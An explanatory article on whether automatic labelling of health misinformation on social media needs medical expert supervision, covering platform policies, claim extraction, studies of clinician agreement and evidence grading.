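# Why automatic labelling of health misinformation on social media still needs expert supervision

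## What health labels are, who applies them now, and the argument over automating them

A health label is a short notice that a social media platform shows on or beside a post containing a false or misleading medical claim. It may be a warning that covers the post, a verdict such as "false", or a correction with a link to evidence. Platforms began attaching these labels in large numbers in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and people and software have shared the work since. Software can now attempt every step, from finding the post to writing the correction. Doctors, fact-checkers and technology companies disagree about whether software should publish labels with no medical specialist involved.

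### One post, from flag to label

In an invented example, a user posts, "Three weeks of beetroot juice and Dad is off his blood pressure tablets. The pills were the problem all along." A program that scans new posts for medical content gives this one a high score and attaches a *flag*, an internal mark that sends a post for checking. Readers cannot see the flag, and the post continues to circulate.

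The system then has to identify the post's claim. The post never states it outright, but a fair reading is that beetroot juice can replace prescribed medicine. In *claim matching*, software compares this claim with ones that people have already checked, and if it finds a match, it can reuse the old verdict in seconds. If it finds none, a *large language model* (LLM), an AI system trained on text, can search for studies and draft a verdict. Suppose it finds trials in which the juice slightly lowered blood pressure, but none in which patients safely stopped taking their tablets. The draft, which becomes a *label* once it appears beside the post, might read: "Beetroot juice may lower blood pressure a little. It does not replace prescribed medicine." The system could also *abstain*, which means giving no verdict and either leaving the post alone or passing it to a person.

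Suppose the post was a joke, or its next line explained that the family doctor had stopped the tablets for good reason. Labelling it false would then be a *wrong label*, or false positive. If the post did mislead and the system left it unlabelled, it would be a *missed post*, or false negative. Adding a human reviewer does not remove either error, because reviewers tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*.

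A few ratios describe how often a labelling system errs. If a system checks 1,000 posts and 50 contain a false claim, the *base rate* is 5%. If it labels 40 of those 50, its *sensitivity*, the share of false claims it catches, is 80%. If it leaves 931 of the other 950 posts unlabelled, its *specificity* is 98%. It wrongly labels the remaining 19, so readers see 59 labels, of which 40 are correct. Its *precision*, the share of its labels that are correct, is therefore about 68%. Nearly a third of the labels are wrong, even though the system is right about 98% of the posts without false claims.

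### Labels, removal and reduced distribution

A label by itself neither deletes a post nor limits how many people the platform shows it to, though platforms have often combined labels with removal and reduced distribution. Rosen (2020), Facebook's vice-president for integrity, explained in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* that when fact-checkers rated a post false, Facebook added a warning label and showed the post to fewer people. It removed posts whose claims could lead to imminent physical harm, such as the claim that drinking bleach cures COVID-19.

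Wrongly labelling a true post does more harm when the platform also reduces its reach, because some people then never learn that it existed. If the platform only adds a label, readers can still see the post and judge it against the label.

Labelling systems also differ in how much they leave to software:

| Arrangement | Who finds the post | Who judges the claim | Who publishes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
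| Fully human | Users or staff | A person | A person |
| Claim matching | Software | A person, once, for the original post | Software, for every copy |
| AI drafting | Users or software | An LLM drafts, people approve or vote | Software, after the approval or vote |
| Fully automatic | Software | Software | Software |

The two middle rows are forms of *partial automation*. In *fully automatic labelling*, no person makes a decision at any point. A *medical expert* is someone trained in clinical medicine, public health or the appraisal of medical studies, as distinct from a professional fact-checker or an ordinary user. *Expert supervision* means that medical experts have the power to change the result. They may approve labels one by one, check a sample, write the rules behind the labels or decide appeals, and they need not read every post.

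### Platform policy from 2020 to 2026

Facebook's pandemic labels were partly automatic from the start. Fact-checkers judged a claim once, and similarity detection found the duplicates. Rosen reported that the platform put warnings on about 40 million posts in March 2020, based on around 4,000 fact-checking articles, and on about 50 million in April, based on around 7,500. The March figures average roughly 10,000 labels per article.

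The company paid independent organisations to make the judgements, and by that April there were more than 60 of them. According to PolitiFact, an American member of the programme, Meta (Facebook's parent company) showed fact-checkers posts, and they chose which claims to examine. They researched each claim using primary sources, interviews and public data before giving a rating. A fact-checker might well interview a doctor, but the process PolitiFact described did not require a medical expert to approve the verdict.

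Twitter began more cautiously. Its *Updating our approach to misleading information* (May 2020) introduced labels for COVID-19 posts that carried a less severe risk of harm but could still mislead. Yoel Roth, its head of site integrity, conceded that the company could not act on every tweet with incomplete or disputed information, according to Inquirer's *Twitter to label disputed COVID-19 tweets*. When Twitter extended the labels to vaccine claims in March 2021, human reviewers made the decisions and the company planned to add automation later, according to Fortune's *Twitter cracks down on COVID vaccine misinformation* (2021). Twitter stopped enforcing its whole COVID-19 misinformation policy on 23 November 2022, a few weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, now called X.

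X was left with *Community Notes*, a system in which users write short corrections to posts and other users rate them. A note appears only if people who have usually disagreed with one another rate it helpful. Meta adopted the same idea in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg announced the end of its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and presented the change as a return to free expression. Meta began testing its notes that March. Three weeks later the first notes became public and the American fact-checking programme closed, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026).

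Since 1 July 2025, X has let developers run *AI note writers*, automated accounts that submit notes for human users to rate. An AI agent must first write practice notes out of public view, and X admits the agent if the company finds those notes helpful, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Will Deploy AI to Write Community Notes, Expand Fact-Checking* (2025). Analytics India Magazine reported that the automated accounts cannot rate other people's notes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight of these accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, by the count in Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X’s Community Notes*.

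On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, including Mexico and Argentina. Users there can sign up as contributors, but the public sees no notes during the test and professional fact-checking continues. Meta's guide *Community Notes* says that once the company is confident that the product works, it will publish notes in these countries and move away from fact-checkers. A note does not reduce a post's reach, though Meta still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm.

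The Oversight Board (2026), a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected the next day. Its co-chairs asked Meta for an analysis of the risks in each country before any launch, data on how notes have performed in the United States, and a decision on fact-checking that does not depend on the success of notes. They urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement, since the two programmes serve different purposes and notes often rely on fact-checks. Most of the dangers the Board listed concern elections, repression and conflict, but the reliance on fact-checks also applies to medicine. Meta requires every note to link to a source, and a volunteer correcting a cancer claim needs someone to have checked it already.

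The change of system has also changed the number of labels. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares the roughly 50,000 notes Meta's American programme produced in a year and a half with the 49.34 million pieces of content that carried a fact-checking label in the European Union in 2025 alone. The EU's larger market cannot account for a ratio of nearly a thousand to one. Mündges says the gap exists mainly because software immediately applies a fact-check to matching posts, whereas each duplicate needs its own community note. Meta describes a partial remedy in which contributors can vote to add a note to identical or nearly identical posts, but each addition still has to wait for human agreement.

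### How many people the claims reach

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 31% use social media for health information or advice at least once a month. For AI chatbots the share was 29%, up from 17% in June 2024. Daily use of social media for health rose from 11% in July 2025 to 16% in May 2026, according to KFF's question-by-question results.

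Only 36% of people who use social media for health information follow up with a doctor most or all of the time. Among uninsured users, 32% gave the lack of a regular provider, or the cost of seeing one, as a major reason for turning to social media. A label may be the only correction seen by people who don't consult a doctor, which makes it more serious to miss a false claim or label a true one.

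AI has made false health advice easy to produce. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), a report by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, identified 232 Facebook profiles and pages, in English and Spanish, that post supposed health advice and steer readers towards supplements, guides and books. Together they have 81.5 million followers, though this total counts people more than once if they follow several accounts, and followers may not see every post. Of these accounts, 36.2% publish videos of AI-generated characters posing as doctors. In one video, with more than 19,000 views, a character said that four fruits starve cancer cells. Maldita.es looked closely at 29 Spanish-language accounts with doctor avatars. All of them had published misinformation about illnesses, and 41% had published misinformation about cancer.

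### The argument for waiting

Those who want medical experts to supervise labels until automatic systems have proved themselves can put their case in five premises.

1. Posts are hard to interpret. Jokes, quotations and family stories can imply a medical claim without stating it.
2. The evidence is often uncertain. A statement that contradicts current advice may be false, or it may be a reasonable hypothesis that nobody has settled.
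3. Errors multiply at scale. Software that copies one wrong verdict to every matching post turns a single mistake into thousands.
4. Wrong labels do harm. They can discredit sound advice, damage the person who gave it and teach readers to ignore labels that are correct.
5. Medical experts make fewer of these errors, or catch them before readers do.

It follows that software should not publish health labels alone, at least until its error rate is known and low.

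A platform may have to reverse a rule on a health claim when the evidence is uncertain. In February 2021 Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to the list of debunked claims that it removed. It took the claim off the list that May, with investigations into the origin of the virus under way. In the statement on false health information that it adopted in October, the World Medical Association (2026), the international federation of national medical associations, accepts that physicians may depart from the consensus if they do so in good faith and are open about the state of the evidence. A labeller has to know the state of the evidence to apply that test.

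If 1% of the EU's 49.34 million labels were wrong, nearly half a million pieces of content would carry a wrong label.

The premise that experts reduce errors needs the most support, and the Facebook episode is evidence against it. Rosen wrote that the company consulted leading health organisations, including the World Health Organization, before it extended the list, and consulted public health experts again when it dropped the claim. Expert advice did not prevent the faulty rule, although it later helped to correct it.

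Medical bodies accept most of these premises but don't draw the whole conclusion. The World Medical Association wants platforms to label false health information and strengthen moderation, but does not specify who should approve the labels. Its position on AI in patient care is stricter. The licensed physician keeps ultimate authority over any output that influences diagnosis or treatment, according to a summary from the health information network HIFA. Extending that rule from a patient's treatment to a public label is debatable. The American Medical Association (AMA) supports fact-checking and lowering the priority that algorithms give to disinformation. Canadian medical associations have jointly condemned the normalising of "clearly false health information", in the words of Academica's *Joint statement to address health misinformation signed by medical associations, researchers*.

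### The argument for automating now

The opposing case begins from the cost of delay.

1. False claims spread within hours, so a label that arrives the next day misses most of the readers who needed it.
2. Medical experts are few and posts are many. No realistic panel could read them all.
3. Experts disagree with one another, so their approval is no fixed standard of truth.
4. AI systems now match or beat doctors on some medical tasks.
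5. A missed post does harm just as a wrong label does, and every post in a queue is a missed post until someone reaches it.

On this view, a platform should compare the automatic system with what would happen without it, which is usually no label. A system that makes some mistakes could still leave readers better informed than a careful one that reaches only a small fraction of posts in time.

Much of the evidence on delay comes from people who defend professional fact-checking. Mündges notes that a viral post usually gathers most of its views in its first hours. LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers, told the Oversight Board that a note on X takes 14 days on average to appear. Fact-checkers have a stake in how notes compare with their own work, and the figure measures how long a divided crowd takes to agree, whereas a doctor on duty might approve a label in minutes.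 The shortage of experts is a harder objection to answer, because accounts like those Maldita.es found can produce videos faster than any clinic could review them.

The claim about AI's medical ability is true of some tasks but unreliable for others. In *Meeting the challenge of health misinformation together*, McLean and Whitty (2026) accept that consumer AI tools could help people with straightforward health concerns. They add that performance varies considerably and that the tools can give inaccurate answers with unwarranted confidence, particularly on subjects already prone to misinformation. A labelling system would deal mostly with those subjects. McLean and Whitty conclude that AI-generated information cannot replace professional judgement. They also caution against blaming misinformation for every unwelcome health decision.

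X has gone furthest towards automation. The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) reported that X presented AI note writers as a way to add context faster, especially during breaking news. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers". Human raters still decide which notes are published, and Columbia Journalism Review found that they have voted down AI notes containing plain factual errors. But these raters are ordinary users, and their check involves no medical expertise.

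The two camps disagree most about new claims. Few people object when software recognises another copy of a cancer cure claim that fact-checkers have already examined, and Mündges, a critic of Meta's notes, counts this matching among the strengths of the older system. Cameron Martel, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University who studies warning labels, makes a similar distinction. Interviewed for *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), Martel called AI very helpful against often repeated myths but pointed to its failures on breaking news, where a model has no body of text to draw on. Martel would have AI systems refer breaking news and claims they cannot easily verify to human fact-checkers, and would audit the whole arrangement continually, but doubts that the companies are currently willing to pay for it.

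## Turning a post into a claim that can be checked

Before anyone can check a post, a person or a program has to decide what it claims. *Claim detection* picks out the statement worth checking. The next step is *claim normalisation*, which *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), an entry in a fact-checking competition, defines as rewriting the statement as one short sentence that carries the post's central idea. If a system extracts the wrong claim, it will search for the wrong studies and may publish an accurate, well-sourced label about something the poster never asserted.

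A medical claim also needs more detail than most. Clinicians looking for studies break a question into its *population* (which patients), its *intervention* (the treatment, food or exposure) and its *outcome* (what the treatment should change). The beetroot post from the earlier example then becomes "among adults with a prescription for blood pressure tablets, drinking beetroot juice instead of the tablets keeps blood pressure under control". The verdict depends on "instead of the tablets", which the poster never wrote. Without those words, the claim is only that beetroot juice lowers blood pressure, which the trials in that example supported.

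### Why posts are hard to restate

Many posts that contain a doubtful medical idea never assert it. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026) had two specialists in cancer care label 400 posts from Reddit cancer forums, then looked at the posts on which the specialists disagreed. Several were questions. One user, for example, asked whether an Epsom salt soak might help an inflamed prostate, which could be read as a request for advice or as an unproven remedy put in front of a forum full of patients. In a larger collection, two language models both classed 1,730 posts as misinformation. A model then sorted those posts by stance and labelled 32% of them as questioning the false idea.

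A labelling system needs a rule for these posts before it checks any evidence. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of breast cancer videos in TikTok's search results, counted a video as misinformation only if it presented, promoted or endorsed a false claim that could cause harm. Mentioning, questioning or correcting the claim did not count. Under that rule, many of the Reddit posts would not count as misinformation, though their medical content would be the same.

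Personal stories raise a similar problem. In one post that split the specialists, a user credited ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug prescribed by their "holistic MD", with shrinking an enlarged prostate. The user may have described the events accurately, but it is doubtful to conclude from one patient's experience that a treatment works, and readers can draw that conclusion even if the post doesn't state it. The TikTok audit counted a story only if it promoted a harmful unsupported claim or encouraged people to reject or avoid standard cancer care. Under an equivalent rule for blood pressure, the beetroot post would count because its writer blames the tablets in the last line.

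Papanikou, Papadakos and colleagues (2024) explain in *Health Misinformation in Social Networks* that satire and parody assume readers will recognise the content as deliberately false. That recognition depends on what readers already know, so a program looking at one post in isolation has little information for identifying a joke. However, satire may be rarer in medicine than in politics. The same survey cites a study of Polish health posts whose initial screening found no satire.

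Corrections are a more serious worry, because people who rebut a false claim usually have to repeat it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) tested whether language models could distinguish asserting a claim from mentioning it to rebut it. Models that failed classed corrections as misinformation, and teaching them the distinction reduced these errors. A platform whose software makes this mistake will put warnings on posts by doctors who are correcting false claims.

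A post can also rest on a false assumption. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply. In each case, the clinician corrected an assumption instead of answering the question as asked. For example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how to remove a splinter, when she needs urgent care in person. On a test set of 100 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 pointed out a false assumption in 88% of its answers, but in 73% it still gave advice based on the assumption. Claude Opus 4.5 gave such advice in 60% of cases, and in 33% even after the researchers had listed the false assumptions for it.

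Models seem to have become better at detecting such premises. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) found that no leading model of early 2025 corrected more than 30% of the false premises in its cancer questions, although its questions and scoring differ from those in *MedRedFlag*. Both papers tested chatbots advising patients, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. A labelling system could similarly confirm a post's stated claim correctly but leave a dangerous assumption uncorrected.

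Finally, the words may be only part of the post. *MMMMM* (2026), a study of how social media users combine images with text to mislead, found that vaccination misinformation disproportionately uses images from news outlets, which lend it credibility. Software that examines only the caption will miss this. In *RELIANCE*, Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) studied TikTok videos about pregnancy and had a language model produce three transcripts of each video, one each for the speech, the visual effects and the text on screen. A false claim might appear in any of them, or only when a viewer combines two.

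### How far research has closed the gap with real posts

For years, researchers trained medical fact-checking software on claims that scientists or editors had written, such as a one-line statement that a particular gene mutation raises the risk of diabetes by age 14. In *Entity-based Claim Representation Improves Fact-Checking of Medical Content in Tweets*, Wührl and Klinger (2022) tested five versions of a leading system on 264 real tweets about COVID-19, supplying the evidence each time. The average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and is low if either is low, was 12.4 out of 100. The systems failed mainly by giving no verdict, and on average they gave the correct verdict for only 8% of the tweets.

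Wührl and Klinger then cut each tweet down to the text connecting two medical terms. The average score rose to 28.7, and the best system's score rose from 45.2 to 62.0. Human annotators had marked the medical terms in advance, so a fully automatic version would probably gain less. For the best system, shortening corrected 74 wrong answers but made 28 right answers wrong. One of those 28 tweets said there was no evidence that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility. The cut removed "no evidence", and the system then refuted the claim that vaccines cause infertility. Its verdict was correct for the fragment, but on a live platform it would have put a "false" label on an accurate post.

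Language models can rewrite a post instead of cutting it. Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *Self-Adaptive Paraphrasing and Preference Learning for Improved Claim Verifiability*, tried this on tweets that a model had generated from known health claims. The F1 score (from 0 to 1) was 0.34 for the full tweet, up to 0.43 for the rewritten claim and 0.46 for the original claim. Rewriting therefore recovered up to about three-quarters of the score lost to informal wording. Even the original claim scored poorly, which suggests that the small model doing the checking was the bigger obstacle.

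Rewriting a post can also remove context, as their example shows. The tweeter says they saw someone claim that boiled garlic water cures COVID-19, and asks whether anyone else has heard this. The extracted claim is "Drinking boiled garlic water cures COVID-19". A fact-checker can work with that sentence, but it omits that the tweeter was passing on a rumour without endorsing it.

Research since 2025 has used material closer to what people actually post. In the 2025 CheckThat! competition, teams had to restate real posts in 20 languages, seven of them without training examples, according to *Reasoning-Guided Claim Normalization for Noisy Multilingual Social Media Posts* (2025). The organisers scored each restatement by its similarity to one written by a person, which is a weak test for medicine because a sentence that has lost the word "not" can still closely resemble the correct one. The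 2026 contest, described in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), included finding the scientific study that a post mentions only informally, a task that matters a good deal for health claims. For video, *ViClaim* (2025) reports that its best model scored 89.9 out of 100 at recognising check-worthy claims in transcripts of YouTube Shorts, but only 77.6 at recognising claims that did not need checking.

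The latest language models can also judge a whole post without first extracting a claim. Pessianzadeh and colleagues tested 21 models on the Reddit posts that their specialists had labelled, and the best reached F1 scores of about 0.89. Wührl and Klinger set a different task in 2022, so comparing the two results does not directly measure progress, but the latest models clearly no longer fail almost completely on informal text, as the old systems did. Isolating the claim still helps. Balloli and colleagues found that models performed about 15% worse when they had to find the inaccuracies in an entire TikTok video than when they checked one claim from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model they tested, had the smallest drop in performance and judged 84.2% of the videos correctly.

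### Five clinicians and twenty claims

All these scores depend on the assumption that each post has a correct answer and that experts can supply it. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by giving clinicians the job an automatic fact-checker is meant to do. They drew claims from Reddit posts on 24 health conditions, in which earlier researchers had marked statements, often only implied, that a treatment causes an outcome. For each claim, software retrieved ten abstracts (summaries of scientific papers) from a database of randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance.

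Five clinical experts, hired through the freelance site Upwork, assessed every claim independently. They rated how well each abstract matched the claim's population, intervention and outcome, and judged whether it supported the claim. They chose one of six overall verdicts: "Supports", "Partially Supports", "Inconclusive", "Partially Refutes", "Refutes" or "No Relevant Abstracts". They could add a second verdict based on their own clinical knowledge, and they explained their reasoning in about 100 words. Each claim took roughly 20 minutes.

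The experts labelled claims in three rounds, of ten, five and five. Agreement stayed low in the second round even after the researchers had clarified what the labels meant, and one post from that round shows why. A user with lupus wrote that a rheumatologist wanted to use prednisone, a steroid, to reduce inflammation in the user's kidneys. The post also mentioned Cytoxan, which suppresses the immune system. Three experts read the same ten abstracts but checked different claims. One took the claim to be about the two drugs together and found that the abstracts supported it. Another considered prednisone alone and found the claim partially refuted. A third found nothing relevant, because every patient in the trials had received prednisone and so no trial had tested it.

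For the final round, the researchers spelled out the population, intervention and outcome of each claim. They also improved the search and used a language model to screen out claims that no trial could ethically test. Five experts each judged five claims, and 20 of their 25 verdicts were "No Relevant Abstracts". All five experts gave that verdict on three of the claims.

The researchers measured agreement with *kappa*, a statistic that allows for lucky matches. Two people who guess at random will sometimes give the same answer, and kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually fill:

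kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. If two doctors agree on 80 posts out of 100 and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa is 0.6. Joseph and colleagues considered about 0.5 a reasonable target for a task with this many possible answers.

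| What the experts judged in the final round | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether an abstract's patients matched the claim | 0.416 |
| Whether its treatment matched | 0.714 |
| Whether its outcome matched | 0.200 |
| Whether the abstract was relevant overall | 0.155 |
| Whether the abstract supported the claim | 0.170 |
| Verdict on the claim from all ten abstracts | 0.124 |
| Verdict on the claim from the expert's own knowledge | −0.184 |

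The experts could agree on which treatment a post was about but had much more trouble agreeing on what the treatment was supposed to do. Three of the posts that Joseph and colleagues discuss help explain why.

In the first, from an epilepsy forum, a user asks whether grapefruit interferes with the drugs oxcarbazepine and levetiracetam, adding "I believe it may make those medications work differently, but I am not sure." (This post illustrates the problem and was not one of the five final-round claims.) The population, intervention and outcome are all fairly clear. But no randomised trial has tested the combination, and one may not be feasible because it could expose people with epilepsy to a harmful interaction. A system limited to trials would therefore have nothing to report, even though a pharmacist might well be able to answer usefully from other evidence.

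In the second, a user with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) writes that their medication stops working for the last ten days of each menstrual cycle. A doctor has suggested contraceptive pills, but the user would rather try herbs, which they believe "are proven to be helping with regulating the cycle". The experts could not tell whether "regulating" meant easing symptoms or skipping periods. They also rejected the premise that the cycle affects the medication, but disagreed over whether a false premise should count against the claim. One comment was that the herbs might not be the user's real concern. A label confirming that some herb regulates the cycle would not address the user's actual problem, a medicine that seems to stop working.

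The third comes from a cystic fibrosis forum, where a user has seen a post recommending pineapple juice for sinus trouble and asks whether anyone has tried it. Nobody mentions an amount or a time frame. If the claim is that the juice works within a few days, Joseph and colleagues treat it as false, but explain that experts could still differ over how false it is. One might call it a small inaccuracy, since the juice may help slowly and a little. Another might call it a serious falsehood, because a patient could rely on the juice in place of a treatment that works better. The two would agree on the biology but disagree about the likely harm.

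### How much the disagreement proves

The kappa of 0.124 is weaker evidence than it looks. The experts were unanimous on three of the five claims, so any two of them gave the same verdict at least 60% of the time. But when 80% of all answers are identical, people answering at random in those proportions would match at least 64% of the time, and kappa measures only agreement beyond that. By the formula above, experts who matched on about 70% of their verdicts would still get a kappa of only about 0.12. With only five claims, a different answer on one or two of them could also have changed kappa substantially.

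The 20 verdicts of "No Relevant Abstracts" are also ambiguous, because the trials may not exist or the search may have missed them. On a small development set, a medical expert rated the retrieved abstracts for relevance, and every search method the researchers tried averaged between 1.5 and 1.7, where 1 means irrelevant and 2 means somewhat relevant. The experts did no searching of their own. They also had to disregard any study that wasn't a trial, although doctors rely on observational research for questions that a trial could not ethically test, such as whether smoking causes disease. Grading such evidence is a separate problem, but excluding it makes more claims look uncheckable than really are.

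The last row of the table shows that when the experts could draw on everything they knew, they agreed less than chance would predict. The limits described above do not explain this result. The verdict was optional and covered the same five claims, so it cannot establish how often clinicians disagree in general. Still, it does not support the idea that an expert's opinion settles questions the literature leaves open.

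Larger studies suggest that agreement between experts depends heavily on which posts they see and what they have to decide. The two cancer specialists in Pessianzadeh and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.85 on whether a post contained misinformation. That figure overstates how well they would agree on a typical set of posts, because the researchers had chosen 200 posts that four language models all classed as misinformation and 200 that the models all cleared, which left out most borderline cases. When two models later sorted the full collection of 133,813 posts, they agreed on only 35% of the posts that either had classed as misinformation. In *RELIANCE*, clinicians agreed about 83% of the time on whether a statement was accurate, but the dataset kept only statements on which at least two of them had given the same answer.

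The cancer specialists' kappa fell to 0.30 for the degree of risk. Pessianzadeh and colleagues also calculated AC1, a statistic that is less distorted by lopsided answers. For the type of misinformation, kappa was also 0.30 but AC1 was 0.60, which means that much of the apparent disagreement came from how kappa handles lopsided answers. For risk, AC1 was only 0.32, so the specialists did differ over how dangerous a false claim was, as Joseph and colleagues describe with the pineapple juice.

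The Reddit users were mostly patients with complicated problems of their own, whereas viral falsehoods tend to be simpler. For example, Maldita.es found a video in which a fake doctor says four fruits starve cancer cells. This claim specifies an intervention and an outcome. Experts would probably agree about it far more often, and they don't need to know the poster's history or ask what the poster meant. The difficulties in *Decide less, communicate more* therefore apply most to support groups and question forums, where a wrong label would also affect someone who is ill and asking for help.

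### Against automation, or against verdicts?

The results from Joseph and colleagues call into question the task set for automatic fact-checkers, which is to give each claim a single grade of truth. A doctor choosing between "Partially Refutes" and "Refutes" faces the same difficulty as a program. Having an expert make that choice would give the label more authority but would not necessarily make it more consistent. The study did not compare clinicians with an automatic fact-checker, so it cannot show that software does the job worse.

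Disagreement between experts also affects automatic systems, because developers train and test them on expert verdicts. If another equally qualified panel would have reached different verdicts, a high score partly measures how well the software has learned one panel's way of judging. This is a reason for caution about accuracy figures on ambiguous posts, and equally about citing expert approval as proof that a label is right.

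The most useful finding for a platform may be that, in discussion, the experts often accepted the reasoning in one another's written explanations even where they had chosen different labels. The researchers reported this from the meetings but did not quantify it. If it holds up, experts would be more useful approving the wording of a correction than picking its category, and the platform might have fewer disputes to settle.

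Joseph and colleagues propose an alternative that is also automated, a system that would talk with a person much as a doctor talks with a patient. It would first ask what the person meant, such as what "regulating the cycle" involves and why they want it, and make any mistaken assumption explicit. Then it would search for evidence. If it found none, it would say so and suggest a related question that research can answer, and if that failed too it would abstain. Its answers would present the range of reasonable expert views instead of a single grade. They imagine it as a browser tool that helps people while they write a post, or as public replies underneath one, possibly with an expert checking the replies.

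The proposal in *Decide less, communicate more* has not been tested, and the paper acknowledges that speed and scale may be obstacles. The proposal also suits patients asking questions better than posts aimed at an audience. Someone worried about grapefruit and epilepsy drugs has good reason to answer a follow-up question, but an account selling supplements does not, and thousands of people may see its video while the system waits for a reply.

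Joseph and colleagues mention a version that needs no reply, in which the system identifies the plausible readings of a claim, checks each one and reports on all of them. They caution that matching the result to what the poster meant would take further research. That may matter less for a public label, since other readers will also have interpreted the post in different ways. The draft label for the beetroot post already covers two readings. According to the label, the juice may lower blood pressure a little but does not replace prescribed medicine, so there is no need to establish which claim the poster meant.

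## Checking the claim against medical evidence

Once a system has isolated a claim, a fact-checking LLM usually takes five steps to check whether the claim is true. It searches for evidence, selects the sources it will rely on, compares them with the claim, reaches a verdict and writes the explanation that readers will see. Each step depends on the one before, so a model that selects a fraudulent paper can do everything else well and still publish a wrong label.

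### Where each step goes wrong

The model turns the claim into queries and runs them on the open web, a database of medical papers or a list of approved sites. A query that repeats the post's wording may miss much of the literature if researchers use different words. Americans post about taking Tylenol or acetaminophen in pregnancy, for example, while European researchers call the same drug paracetamol. Some official websites also block automated visitors.

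A model may accept a document as a reliable source because it looks like a scientific paper. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* describes papers about an invented disease that supposedly gave people red, irritated eyes after too much screen time. The papers named a university and a city that don't exist, and one line stated that the whole paper was invented. Within weeks, chatbots were mentioning the disease to users who described their symptoms. A labelling system with this weakness could clear a post selling eye drops for the disease.

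When the model compares a claim with a source, it has to make sure that both concern the same patients, treatment and outcome. The usual mistake is to accept a near match. In 2020, Australian researchers reported that ivermectin stopped the coronavirus from multiplying in laboratory cells. They used a concentration far higher than normal doses produce in a patient's blood, so the result does not support a post recommending ivermectin as a treatment. A model that matches only the drug, the virus and the word "inhibits" could wrongly conclude that the study supports the post.

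Many systems sort claims into the three categories of FEVER, a widely used dataset that Papanikou and colleagues describe: supported, refuted and not enough information. The danger is that a system may label a claim refuted when the evidence is only missing. In early March 2021, a model checking whether AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine could cause unusual blood clots would have found no such side effect in the official product information. On 7 April, the European Medicines Agency concluded that these clots, which occurred with low blood platelets, should be listed as a very rare side effect.

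A system can avoid some of these errors by leaving a post unlabelled when the model reports low confidence. Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation*, tested such confidence reports in four OpenAI models, of which GPT-4 Turbo performed best. Confidence correlated with accuracy on simple tasks (0.72) but was a less reliable guide when a post required subjective or contextual judgement. Those models are old, and the confidence reports of newer ones may be more reliable, but a platform would need to test that before relying on them.

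A label's written explanation can be wrong even if its verdict is right. In a 2026 study in *BMJ Open*, researchers asked popular chatbots about health topics prone to misinformation and checked the references they gave. According to the clinical reference service epocrates, the median reference list was 40% complete, some references were fabricated, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. Suppose a label correctly states that a diet does not cure cancer but cites a trial that never took place. Readers who look for the trial will have good reason to distrust the label, and the person selling the diet can publicise a real error.

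### How medicine grades evidence

Even a genuine, relevant study may deserve little weight. Random assignment should make the groups in a trial alike except for the treatment. In an observational study, researchers record what people already do, and those who choose a treatment may be richer or healthier than those who don't. For years, observational studies suggested that hormone therapy after the menopause protected women's hearts. In 2002 a large American trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found slightly more heart disease among women taking combined hormones than among those taking a placebo.

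A *systematic review* gathers all the studies that meet stated criteria, and its authors often pool the results. Guideline panels commonly rate the certainty of such evidence with a system called GRADE, which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

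- flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies
- results that conflict without a good explanation
- patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question
- too few patients or events for a precise estimate
- signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished

Experts who rate medical evidence can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large or grows with the dose. Both are true of smoking and lung cancer, which is why doctors are certain of that link without a trial.

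A GRADE rating applies to all the evidence on one outcome, so a model cannot derive it from a single abstract. Abstracts often omit how many patients dropped out, and they do not show whether other studies went unpublished. A model with access to full papers and trial registries could attempt most of the assessment, but even trained reviewers disagree about some of the judgements involved.

Grading also helps to separate two statements that sound alike, "there is no evidence for this" and "there is evidence against this". In an invented trial, 100 people take a supplement and 100 do not, and three in each group fall ill. The risk in one group divided by the risk in the other is exactly 1, so the trial found no difference. But with so few illnesses, chance could be hiding a large effect. Statisticians express this with a *95% confidence interval*, roughly the range of true effects that fit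 the data:

standard error (on a logarithmic scale) = √(1/3 − 1/100 + 1/3 − 1/100) ≈ 0.80

95% confidence interval = e^(±1.96 × 0.80) ≈ 0.2 to 4.8

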